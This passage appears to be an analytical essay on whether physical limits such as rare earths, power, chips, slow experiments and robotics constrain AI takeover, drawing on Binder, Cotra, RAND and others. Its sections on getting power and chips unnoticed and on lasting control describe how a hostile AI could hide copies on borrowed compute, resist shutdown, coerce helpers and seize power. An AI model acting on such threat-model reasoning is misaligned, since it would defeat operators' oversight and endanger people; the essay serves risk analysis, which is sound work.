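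As an illustration, a humanoid robot with three kilograms of magnets that are 3% dysprosium would need 90 grams of the metal. Binder estimates that miners might have to produce 50 to 100 times that weight in mixed rare earths, or 4.5 to 9 kilograms per robot. World output in 2024, about 390,000 tonnes, would then be enough for 43 to 87 million robots. Geology would not prevent the production of the half a million humanoids that Smart Analytics Global forecasts for 2030, but it would raise costs for an industry that wanted to make hundreds of millions a year. Ferrite magnets need no rare earths, but they are only about a tenth as good by the standard measure of magnet strength, so a robot would need bigger and heavier motors.

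Politics could cut the supply much sooner. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a case-by-case licence to sell seven of them abroad, including dysprosium. In October 2025, China announced controls on five more, on some processing equipment, and on foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, it suspended the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026, it extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*.

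China has also suspended a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms companies use. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the suspension now expires on 27 January 2027 and that the general licensing rules remain in force. At the end of 2026, then, an American robot maker can buy magnets containing dysprosium from China only if the Chinese government approves the export.

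A supplier's refusal to sell can stop one buyer's supply overnight while a rival pays the normal price, and the government behind the refusal can change its mind just as quickly. Poor ore instead raises costs gradually for every buyer, and a buyer with enough money, energy and machines can carry on. Binder's growth model covers only this gradual kind of scarcity. AI can't make a ministry issue a licence, though it might help a company design a motor that needs less dysprosium.

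Refusals to sell also tend to weaken over time, because they push buyers to find other sources. The disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 had a similar effect. About 20 million barrels of oil a day had passed through the strait, and the IEA calls the loss the largest energy supply shock in history, even though the oil was still in the ground. According to Hindustan Times, some of the affected countries then bought many more electric cars, and trade in solar panels and batteries rose. The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, warned them not to replace one dependency with another. New mines and refineries for rare earths would take years to build, so China's controls could cause a long delay for a foreign robot industry, but they would do little to slow robot makers inside China.

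### Getting power and chips unnoticed

An AI system acting against its operators would need computers that they couldn't simply switch off. How easily it could hide them depends mostly on how many copies of itself it wanted to run. Binder's figures are for a server that performs about 3 × 10^16 operations a second and draws about 12 kilowatts. Karnofsky assumed that one copy of a human-level AI system needs 10^14 operations a second, while Binder uses an estimate of 10^15 for matching a human brain. If the servers ran at full speed, the power needed would be:

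| Copies running at once | At 10^14 operations per second each | At 10^15 operations per second each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 kilowatts | 400 kilowatts |
| 1 million | 40 megawatts | 400 megawatts |
| 300 million | 12 GW | 120 GW |

A thousand copies of an AI system could fit on 3 to 33 servers in an ordinary commercial building, and few people would notice. A million copies would take at least a fair-sized data centre. The 300 million copies in Karnofsky's scenario would need between 12 GW and 120 GW, the upper figure being the present capacity of all the world's data centres.

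No one could build on that scale in secret. The IEA already uses satellite images to find large AI sites, and each site needs land, cooling equipment and either a grid connection or its own power plant. The chips, memory and turbines come from a small number of manufacturers with long waiting lists, so a large new customer would stand out. But a satellite image of a data centre can't show who controls the company that owns it or what the computers are doing.

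An AI system could also avoid construction by using computers already running, in the ways Karnofsky describes. One per cent of the 17 GW at the sites the IEA tracks is 170 MW, enough to run roughly 400,000 to 4 million copies on the same assumptions. Electricity use would probably not reveal them, because chips draw power for unauthorised work just as they would for a customer's, and the demand from an AI data centre's servers can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA.

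The owners might also notice slower jobs, unexplained bills or strange network traffic, and could then shut the machines down. Running on borrowed computers would give an AI system time to plan, write software and contact people, but not a growing supply of chips or a power station that it controlled. Those would require new construction or the cooperation of people who already own such things.

An AI system might get that cooperation without deceiving anyone about the buildings. Companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on sites for AI systems they trust. If one of those systems were secretly working against its operators, they would openly keep giving it more electricity and chips, believing they were expanding their own business.

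## Whether new technology has to wait for physical experiments

With enough chips and electricity, AI systems could do thousands of years' worth of thinking about a single problem. Whether this would produce a new technology depends partly on how much of the answer is already in existing data. If most of it is, AI might quickly design a machine that nobody can build today. Otherwise, someone has to run experiments, which take equipment, physical labor and time.

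### What thinking can't supply

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine Wired, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), he imagines an AI smarter than any human appearing in February 2045 and argues that "not much" would happen the next day. The AI could read every paper on ageing and still not know how a cell ages, because nobody has done the necessary experiments. A simulated cell could run much faster than a real one, but someone would still have to check the simulation against real cells, which grow at their usual speed.

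Kelly accepts that such an AI would probably speed up science a lot. His argument therefore counts against discoveries within a day or a year, but counts little against discoveries within a decade, so it doesn't support his advice that readers can relax. The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy* adds that persistence and imagination often matter more in science than IQ. This is a weaker point, because software can keep trying without getting tired or bored.

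Amodei also thinks that slow experiments, missing data and the laws of physics limit what extra intelligence can achieve. He adds that some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict, and that laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people restrict what researchers can do. A criminal or a hostile AI system could ignore those restrictions, for example by running a drug trial without permits, but still wouldn't know whether the drug worked until someone had taken it.

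Despite these limits, Amodei expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology, and that more good researchers could make ten times as many. His main example is CRISPR, a method of editing genes. Biologists knew about the bacterial defence system behind it in the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. This delay suggests that biology sometimes lacks ideas more than data. But he chose this example with hindsight, and nobody knows how many other neglected observations would have led nowhere.

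### Where prediction fails

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos puts some predictions beyond any intelligence, however much computing power it has. For example, weather simulations are less accurate than a guess from historical averages when forecasting more than about ten days ahead.

AI Impacts' *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* works through a simpler case. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with radius R, separated by gaps of length L. Suppose a player's aim is slightly off, so the ball hits the curved edge of a disk at a slightly different point. It then leaves at a slightly different angle, and the error widens as the ball crosses the gap. By the next disk:

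new error ≥ (2L / R) × old error

If R is 2 centimetres and L is 5 centimetres, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error that starts at the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, reaches at least 5^12 × 10^-10 metres, or 2.4 centimetres, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody could predict whether the ball would hit the next disk or miss it.

Better measurement helps surprisingly little:

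| Error at the start | Bounces until the error is as large as a disk's radius |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | About 3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | About 8 |
| 0.1 nanometres (one atom) | About 12 |

Each thousandfold improvement in precision adds only about four bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents much improvement beyond the last row, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its speed less certain.

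The calculation is sound, but readers can easily conclude too much from it. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the same reasoning would seem to rule out human planning too. People can plan because they avoid chaos or control it. For instance, a double pendulum swings chaotically when left alone, but a fast vibration can hold it upright. AI Impacts similarly observes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps that return it. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that a capable AI would likewise choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable things.

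Chaos in the brain is probably weak protection against recruitment, although Heninger and Johnson suggest it might make people harder to manipulate. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI system raised average donations without having to predict what any one donor would do. Chaos would be a greater obstacle to a plan that needed a particular person to do a particular thing on a particular day.

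Chaos also makes it harder to carry out a long plan without watching what happens. An AI system can correct its course instead of predicting everything, but then it needs sensors, and actuators that respond in time.

### Getting more from each experiment

A better mind might need fewer experiments. Suppose a machine keeps failing, there are 1,000 possible causes, and each test takes a week. An engineer who checks the causes one at a time needs about 500 tests on average. A cleverer engineer might design tests that each rule out half of the remaining causes, and would need only ten, because 2^10 is slightly more than 1,000. With enough equipment, an engineer could instead test all the causes at once and finish in a week.

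| Method | Number of tests | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One cause at a time | About 500 | Nearly 10 years |
| Ruling out half each time | 10 | 10 weeks |
| All at once | 1,000 | 1 week |

Intelligence greatly reduces the time here, but never to less than one week. Ruling out half the causes also requires a suitable test, and a test with only two possible results can't rule out more than half on average. If the real cause isn't on the list, all three engineers have to come up with other possible causes.

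Running experiments in parallel stops helping when one experiment depends on what another produces. Engineers can't fix an engine's faults in a second version until they have tested the first. Many projects can run side by side, but each still needs a few rounds of trial and error. Amodei therefore finds it much easier to believe in 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years than in 100 years of progress in one year.

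Simulation can replace experiments when researchers know the rules and have enough data. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, can save biologists months of laboratory work on a single protein. Kelly is too strict if he means that every simulated result needs its own slow check, because researchers can trust a widely tested simulation for similar cases. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. Simulation is much less reliable where such measurements are missing, as they are for a robot's grip.

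Better designs can also make the tests shorter. Amodei points out that drug trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with four times the effect needs about a sixteenth as many patients. Regulators approved the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months. But a larger effect doesn't shorten the wait for harms that take ten years to appear. A reader replying to Amodei suggests that human-like robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold. That seems possible for work that is mostly handling samples, but robots can't make cells grow faster.

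### What novices managed in a laboratory

If AI advice could make up for missing laboratory skill, beginners with that advice should do better than beginners without it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants attempted five tasks that stood in for virology work that could be put to dangerous use. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

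Four people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). A difference of one person is not evidence that the models made people worse. Experts had forecast that 27% of people with language models and 12% of those without would complete them. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

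The other results lean slightly in the models' favour. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they typically finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the language-model group reached the step. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range is 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the true effect could be slightly harmful, nearly zero or quite large.

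The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful source, perhaps because videos can show careful handling. The models often made mistakes in a task that required exact technical choices, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Also, 40% of the participants with language models never uploaded a picture to them.

The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger ones available in late 2026. It also doesn't measure what a determined criminal could do. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier, but they couldn't study at home, ask an expert or continue after eight weeks. The trial does show that a model's high score on written biology questions doesn't reliably predict what a beginner can do with its help.

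### Laboratories run by AI

Beginners' lack of manual skill matters less if robots do the lab work. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston, owned by Ginkgo Bioworks, to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins without living cells. GPT-5 chose what went into each mixture, analysed the results, wrote notes and designed the next batch. Software checked that the robots could carry out each design.

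After six rounds over six months, the best mixture produced a test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. The yield also rose by 27%. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 different mixtures, while OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives more than 36,000. By either count, the 40% reduction reflects the robots' capacity to test tens of thousands of mixtures as well as GPT-5's judgement.

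GPT-5 did show some judgement. It suggested several ingredients that had been important to the previous record before anyone gave it the paper describing that record. But people still did a good deal:

- They prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines.
- They adjusted some of the ingredients after GPT-5's notes pointed out that identical mixtures were giving different results.
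- They bought ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for, though they couldn't find suppliers for some.
- Halfway through, they improved two of the main inputs and gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and the record-holders' paper.

Results improved sharply after these last changes, but so much changed at once that nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The $422 figure also comes from tests that staff did by hand in small tubes, not from the robots' plates. OpenAI says the result still has to be shown for other proteins.

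Each reaction was supposed to run for about 20 hours, so six rounds required at least five days of waiting for the reactions. The rest of the six months went on work such as running hundreds of plates, preparing materials and improving the process. More robots and better planning could shorten most of that work. The delay that no intelligence could remove was therefore a small part of this project's total time, but it would be much larger in a study of ageing.

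Robots can make samples of new materials faster than people can reliably identify them. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, chooses recipes for inorganic materials, makes them and interprets the measurements. In 2023 its developers reported 41 new compounds in 17 days, but other chemists disputed how many were new. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, the developers published a correction in January 2026 that revised their claims about both the novelty of the materials and the success of the syntheses.

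The same survey describes a 2025 test of AI systems operating an atomic-force microscope, which maps the shape of a surface with a tiny probe. Systems that answered questions about the subject well did not reliably do well in the laboratory, and some deviated from their instructions. In August 2026 Anthropic previewed a common interface for AI systems to control laboratory and factory equipment. Such an interface would make it much cheaper to connect AI to instruments, but when early users tried it on microscopes, robot arms and lasers, some failures still needed an expert who understood what had physically gone wrong.

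### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Experts' knowledge is often tacit. Lee thinks chip factories depend on it so heavily that restarting them might take decades if all their workers vanished.

Cotra gives two answers in the debate with Lee. The first is that AI systems will already have learned what the workers know. Chip factories are so valuable that companies have a strong reason to train AI on the work, rewarding it when it gets a machine running properly. The second is that very capable AI could relearn whatever was missing by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving through trial and error.

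Companies would have to do the training while the workers are still there. Lee doubts the savings would be large, because he expects that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks, leaving repair and troubleshooting, which are rarer and harder to learn from recordings. Cotra replies that the main gain would be the ability to build more factories, since AI companies want more chips than manufacturers can supply. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, adds that a chip factory depends on thousands of suppliers, and that nobody has much reason to train AI on the work of a small firm that makes one valve. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover such cases.

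Relearning a manufacturing process requires physical experiments, which can be slow. A silicon wafer typically spends about three months in a factory before it becomes finished chips. Engineers measure wafers along the way and run many tests in parallel, so they don't always have to wait that long to judge a change. But some faults appear only at the end, and for those, engineers can try only about four successive rounds of fixes a year.

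The laboratory trial gives Cotra's side a little support. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to struggle to keep cells alive, because people usually learn this from a mentor, but more than half of the participants who had only the internet managed it. So some tacit knowledge is easier to pick up than experts think. The result may not apply to chip manufacturing, though, because there are plenty of videos about cell culture, and chip manufacturers keep their methods secret.

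For most purposes Lee's example is too pessimistic, since workers won't all disappear overnight and AI systems could watch them and ask them questions for years. But it exactly fits the case of an AI system that killed everyone, because that system would have to keep the factories going with only the knowledge it had collected by then.

### The nanotechnology shortcut

Some people expect AI to do without today's factories. Kelly wrote his essay partly to argue against a scenario from the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the scenario, a new AI learns to design artificial proteins within hours and orders them from laboratories by email. Two days later the proteins arrive and assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced devices.

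The engineer K. Eric Drexler did the most to develop the idea of machines that build with individual molecules. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he proposed "assemblers", molecular machines that would hold reactive molecules in the right place to form a bond. They could build almost any stable structure, including more assemblers, by repeating this step. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes gears, bearings and small factories made of diamond-like materials.

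Such machines would be useful only in huge numbers. A gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms, so an arm that placed a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to build one gram. Building a gram a day would take about 580 billion arms. If the arms could copy themselves, one arm could become that many in about 39 doublings, which is why self-copying is so important to the most dramatic forecasts.

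Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could never work. He had two main objections. An assembler's "fingers" would be made of atoms too, so there wouldn't be room for enough fingers to control every atom in a reaction. The atoms being moved would also stick to the fingers and not come off.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that grip separate atoms. His machines would bring whole molecules together and let ordinary chemistry form the bond. He pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins in every living cell by following genetic instructions. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon. Drexler said his machines would work more like a factory,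 positioning molecules mechanically instead of using water and enzymes. Smalley still thought pushing two molecules together gave far too little control over how they reacted.

Drexler had the stronger argument on whether molecular machines can exist, because every bacterium contains machines that build copies of themselves. Smalley's doubts about dry machines made of diamond are harder to dismiss, since there are no examples in nature. Two able scientists couldn't settle the matter by reasoning. Much better computer simulations might settle parts of it, because physicists know the laws that govern chemical bonds. But exact calculations require too much computing power as the number of atoms grows, so a complete machine would still need to be tested physically.

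In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots: deadly threat or dead-end?* (2023), the pseudonymous physicist titotal reviewed what researchers had built and found a very small field that consisted mostly of computer calculations. Experimenters had used fine probes to move individual atoms on surfaces, but nobody had come close to building a working assembler. Few people had worked on the problem, with little money, so the lack of progress is only weak evidence that assemblers are impossible. It is much stronger evidence that an AI system would have to start near the beginning, without the decades of measurements that AlphaFold had.

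According to one reply to Amodei, nanotechnology would remove the limit on how fast AI can run experiments. It might, but an AI system would first have to develop the nanotechnology in ordinary laboratories. Living cells are an easier starting point than diamond, and Cotra has "semi-biological" machines in mind as well as robots. Cells would give an AI system parts that already work and copy themselves, but the system would also face the slow growth and poor data that hold biologists back now. The evidence doesn't rule out a fast breakthrough, but nothing built so far supports a forecast that one would take only days.

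## How the risk changes as each limit falls

A breakthrough in nanotechnology could remove most physical limits at once. Otherwise, the limits will probably fall at different times, and how much each change matters depends on the outcome people are worried about. An AI system needs far less physical capacity to injure one person than to start a pandemic, hold power over people or survive without them.

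### Local harm and catastrophe

Physical limits already do little to prevent local harm, since an AI system that broke into a chemical plant's controls could open a valve. The remaining protection is mostly computer security, along with mechanical safeguards that software can't override.

Capable robots would bring more machines into contact with people. Suppose one robot in a million seriously injures someone each year because of a fault or a hijacking. Then 100,000 humanoid robots would cause one such injury a decade, and 100 million would cause 100 a year, which is still far fewer than cars cause now.

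A catastrophe usually takes more preparation. Someone who wants to start a pandemic has to obtain materials, do skilled laboratory work and check the results. AI-run laboratories would help most with the laboratory work. In the 2026 trial with novices, language models made little difference to the core tasks, partly because participants still had to do everything by hand. If robots could carry out an AI system's instructions, the attacker's lack of skill would no longer matter much.

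An automated laboratory would also employ fewer technicians who might question a strange request. But a few companies would probably own most such laboratories at first, and each could check what its customers ordered. Safety would then depend more on these companies' checks and less on technicians' judgement. Good checks could catch more dangerous orders than a busy technician does, but a flaw in them could let through every order that exploited it.

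General-purpose robots and self-copying factories matter more for an attack with weapons than for a disease, which spreads without machines. An army of drones needs factories, which people would have a chance to notice. But if automated industry were already producing millions of drones for delivery companies, a few thousand extra would be much harder to spot.

### Lasting control

To hold power, an AI system would have to keep its computers running while people tried to switch them off, and get its orders obeyed for years. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. For that to change, Axios writes, AI systems would have to get much better at planning long projects alone, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.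 Most of these abilities depend mainly on software, so much of today's protection could disappear before anyone builds a capable robot.

Robots would make the most difference to enforcement. Every ruler so far has needed police and soldiers, who might change sides. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup collapsed within days. An AI system that ruled through people would face the same danger. One with robots that could guard and repair its data centres and arrest opponents would need the loyalty of far fewer people.

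Self-copying factories would let an AI system replace any robots or chips that people destroyed. Without these factories, each loss would weaken the system, and people might wear it down even if they lost the first fight.

### Survival without people

Whether AI systems can survive without people also affects whether they could cause human extinction. RAND studied the extinction risk in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Michael Vermeer, the lead author, describes the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

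Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They considered only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. A collapse of civilisation that left survivors didn't count as extinction.

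They examined three scenarios:

- Nuclear war. Even if an AI system could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all farmland.
- Engineered disease. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal, but isolated communities would hide from it, and the AI system would have to reach them too.
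- Deliberate heating of the planet. Industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred megatons could leave people nowhere to live.

RAND's team found no plausible route to extinction through nuclear war, but couldn't rule out extinction through disease. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes RAND's report at length, the team called the heating scenario a "true extinction threat" but found it unclear what AI would contribute.

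The difficulty of keeping production secret is a large obstacle to the heating scenario. Making 300 million tonnes of the gases over ten years would require 30 million tonnes a year, which would be a conspicuous new branch of the chemical industry today. If the economy had doubled ten times, the same plants would be about a thousand times smaller relative to it. Automated industry would therefore make the gases easier to produce and to hide.

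Vermeer concludes that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: extinction as its objective, control over key physical systems, the ability to win people's help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. He judges that killing everyone would be very hard but not impossible. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of many possible causes, likewise concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but can't be ruled out.

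Of the requirements, operating without maintainers depends most on physical limits. It applies even to an AI system that doesn't care about its own survival. In the disease scenario, according to The Sociable, the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died, and the system would stop before it reached the survivors. The requirement may matter less in the heating scenario, because the gases would keep warming the planet after the last computer failed.

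The effects of each change on the four outcomes are roughly these:

| Outcome | Main limits today | If capable robots arrive | If self-copying factories arrive | If AI-run laboratories arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local harm | Computer security and mechanical safeguards | More machines near people to hijack | More robots, so more accidents and attacks | Some new hazards inside laboratories |
| Catastrophe | Materials, skilled work, testing and secrecy | Fewer helpers who might refuse or talk | Weapons in large numbers become cheap and easier to hide | Lack of laboratory skill stops mattering much; materials and order checks remain |
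| Lasting control | People can refuse orders and cut the power | Machines can guard, repair and enforce | AI systems can replace what their opponents destroy | New weapons may become possible |
| Survival without people | Nearly all physical work | AI systems can maintain what already exists | AI systems can make new chips, robots and power plants | AI systems can relearn lost know-how and find substitutes for scarce materials |

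### Whether control comes first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, thinks RAND set the wrong test. It argues that people who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. An AI system could likewise take control by showing enough force to make resistance seem hopeless. If its goal were human extinction, it could then cause it by any method and at any speed.

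The objection is right that an AI system could acquire the ability to operate without maintainers after taking over, so the lack of that ability today doesn't show that a takeover would fail. RAND's study considers a system that has to hide its work from people who are free to stop it. A system already in control could order people to build the gas plants, or the robots that would later replace them.

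The Rotterdam example is weaker support for the idea that control would be easy. The German army had invaded four days earlier, had troops in the city and was threatening to bomb Utrecht next, so the Dutch were surrendering to an army that could occupy the country. Germany then governed largely through Dutch officials and police, and lost control five years later when stronger armies arrived. An AI system that could threaten people but not occupy territory would be in a worse position, unless enough people were willing to occupy it on the system's behalf.

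RAND's physical findings could be correct even if the objection is right, but they address a narrower question than many readers might assume. They are good evidence that a sudden attempt to kill everyone would probably fail while AI still needs maintainers, but they provide little information about how likely a takeover is.

### How many people an AI population needs

An AI system in control would still need people to maintain it. In a debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and argued that a few coerced or willing helpers would matter much more once that number fell to thousands or hundreds.

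She would like someone to replace her guess with a detailed map of AI production. It would cover the machines, power plants and workers needed to sustain millions of AI systems, and how many of those workers could die without affecting the systems. Researchers could start at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures many of the leading AI chips, by recording which tasks people do and which tasks machines do.

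The number needed is only half of the calculation. What matters for refusal is the share of capable people who would have to cooperate:

share who must cooperate = people needed / people able to do the work

Robots reduce the number needed. AI instructions, given through an earpiece for example, increase the number able. Suppose that 20 million people are needed and only 25 million know how to do the work. If instructions could make any of the world's roughly 5 billion working-age people useful, the share would change as follows:

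| People needed | People able to do the work | Share who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 25 million specialists | 80% |
| 20 million | 5 billion people with AI instructions | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 25,000 specialists | 4% |
| 1,000 | 5 billion people with AI instructions | 1 in 5 million |

The figures for specialists are invented, but they show that people could lose most of their power to refuse while AI still needed millions of them. A strike by specialists works because nobody else can do their jobs.

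The 0.4% is an extreme case. Instructions can't supply tacit knowledge that the AI system lacks and, as Lee points out, the willing people would have to be in the right places. The other 99.6% could also block the roads or cut the power lines. With a small workforce, opponents have fewer people to find and stop. An AI system might easily keep a thousand helpers at a handful of known sites loyal, but an army that could reach the sites might remove them in a day.

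It may be hard to tell when AI no longer needs people. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and nobody knows how replaceable those people are. Whether AI still needs people also depends on what companies have built. AI systems might have all the necessary skills while people still maintained the power stations. If everyone then died, the systems might struggle to build robots before the electricity failed, although Cotra says they might find a way around this.

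### Dependence and control

Depending on people gives AI systems a reason to keep them alive, but it may also give AI systems a reason to control them. Slaveholders in the American South depended on enslaved people for much of their wealth, and used patrols and violence to keep them working. Several states also made it illegal to teach enslaved people to read. The slaveholders' dependence didn't free anyone, because they had armed force and enslaved people had little chance to organise a general refusal to work.

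People facing a hostile AI system would start in a much stronger position, since they own the power stations and control the armies. They could use that advantage only if they knew the system was acting against them and enough of them together refused to work. They would also have to accept the harm caused by shutting down its data centres, which by then might also be running hospitals, payment systems and food deliveries.

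Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, treats people's physical abilities as a source of bargaining power. AI systems that can't maintain themselves can benefit from good relations with people who can maintain them, and people might delay AI's independence to keep that advantage. But he warns that this could entrench a conflict with AI systems meant to maintain their own existence. A system that would otherwise have cooperated might come to see its dependence as a threat and try to end it.

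Yamakawa also estimates that AI systems could take more than a century to become fully independent of people with current technology, and much less time with human help. The estimate of a century is weakly supported, because he relied on language models to rate the difficulty of each of the 21 technologies involved. The claim about human help is more plausible, because an AI system's quickest way to stop needing people would be to have them build the robots and factories that replace them.

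Companies might automate the AI supply chain without an AI system asking them to, since Cotra expects them to do so as soon as they can. An AI system could also manipulate or coerce people into building what was missing. AI systems' dependence on people therefore offers the most protection if people try to preserve it, but companies have a strong commercial reason not to.

### From adequacy to supremacy

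Barely surviving without people is a long way from doing better without them. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three milestones by imagining that everyone in a sector suddenly stops work:

- Adequacy is the point at which the machines can still produce something, however little.
- Parity is the point at which losing the AI systems would slow the sector more than losing the people.
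- Supremacy is the point at which output would rise if the people left, because working with them costs more than they contribute. Chess programs are already there.

Farming hasn't reached adequacy, because if nobody could work on farms, the machines would stand idle and everyone would starve. This is true even though tractors and harvesters do most of the heavy work and yields would collapse without them. A machine's contribution to output is therefore a poor guide to whether it could operate without people.

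Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. She thinks AI research may already be close to adequacy. She expects parity a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI systems could probably learn physical skills from far fewer examples. AI production would then depend mainly on making enough actuators and deploying AI in enough places.

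Adequacy in AI production would be roughly the point at which AIs could only just sustain themselves without people. An AI population that killed everyone at that point would survive, but its output would collapse, so it would still have a strong practical reason to keep people working. That reason would be weaker at parity and gone at supremacy.

Cotra thinks that supremacy in AI production would extend to practically any physical goal whose success an outsider could check, such as launching a rocket or mining ore, and that human help would make the result worse. She writes that by then every country would rely entirely on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

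Her conclusion about militaries needs two further assumptions. The first is that governments would give machines every military job that machines did better than people. A government could keep human crews on some weapons and accept weaker forces, though its rivals might not do the same. The second is that the AI systems would act together. If the systems controlling one country's forces stayed loyal to people, a takeover would mean a war between machines, and people would have little influence on how it ended.

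### Power among people

AI systems that always obeyed their owners could still change which people hold power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI. Most of the physical limits that restrain a hostile AI system also restrain a dictator or a country seeking military dominance.

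Binder gives a simple calculation for countries. If automated industry doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead will have four times the production of an otherwise equal rival. More generally:

advantage = 2^(lead / doubling time)

By his estimate, an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months, so a two-year lead would make the leader's economy about 2.3 times the size of its rival's. If both then grow at the same rate, the ratio stays fixed but the absolute gap widens.

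The calculation assumes that both countries start with equally large industries. At one doubling a year, a rival that began with twice as many factories would cancel a year of the lead. China, which manufactures more than any other country, could be such a rival. An advantage in drones and shells wouldn't stop a country with nuclear weapons from retaliating. Producing four times as much could still decide a long conventional war, especially between countries without nuclear weapons.

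Population would matter less to military power. Binder expects that a small country with an automated industry could field more firepower than a much larger country without one. That might help a small democracy defend itself, but it could help a small dictatorship just as much.

The same change could weaken citizens' influence over their own governments. Binder argues that governments have always needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has helped make rulers accountable. If machines produced the wealth and fought the wars, rulers could ignore their citizens more safely. He compares the result to states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers can already safely ignore their people, and often do.

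Oil states don't all behave this way. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, probably because it already had strong courts, parties and elections. Pensioners in many democracies have a lot of influence, although few of them work or could fight. So institutions can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. But those institutions developed in countries that did need most of their citizens, and nobody knows how well they would last if that need disappeared for everyone at once.

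Robot soldiers that never refuse orders pose a more direct danger. Today, a leader who wants to cancel an election needs thousands of people to carry out illegal orders. If police and troops were automated, a few people who controlled the software might be enough. This could happen long before automated factories double every year, because a government could buy its robots from ordinary factories.

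### What cheap production would give people

Removing physical limits would also bring large benefits. Binder thinks that within about a decade of full automation, every person could have the living standard of a wealthy American. The machines that build drones could build houses and hospitals instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that rapid technological progress could bring medical advances that greatly extend healthy life.

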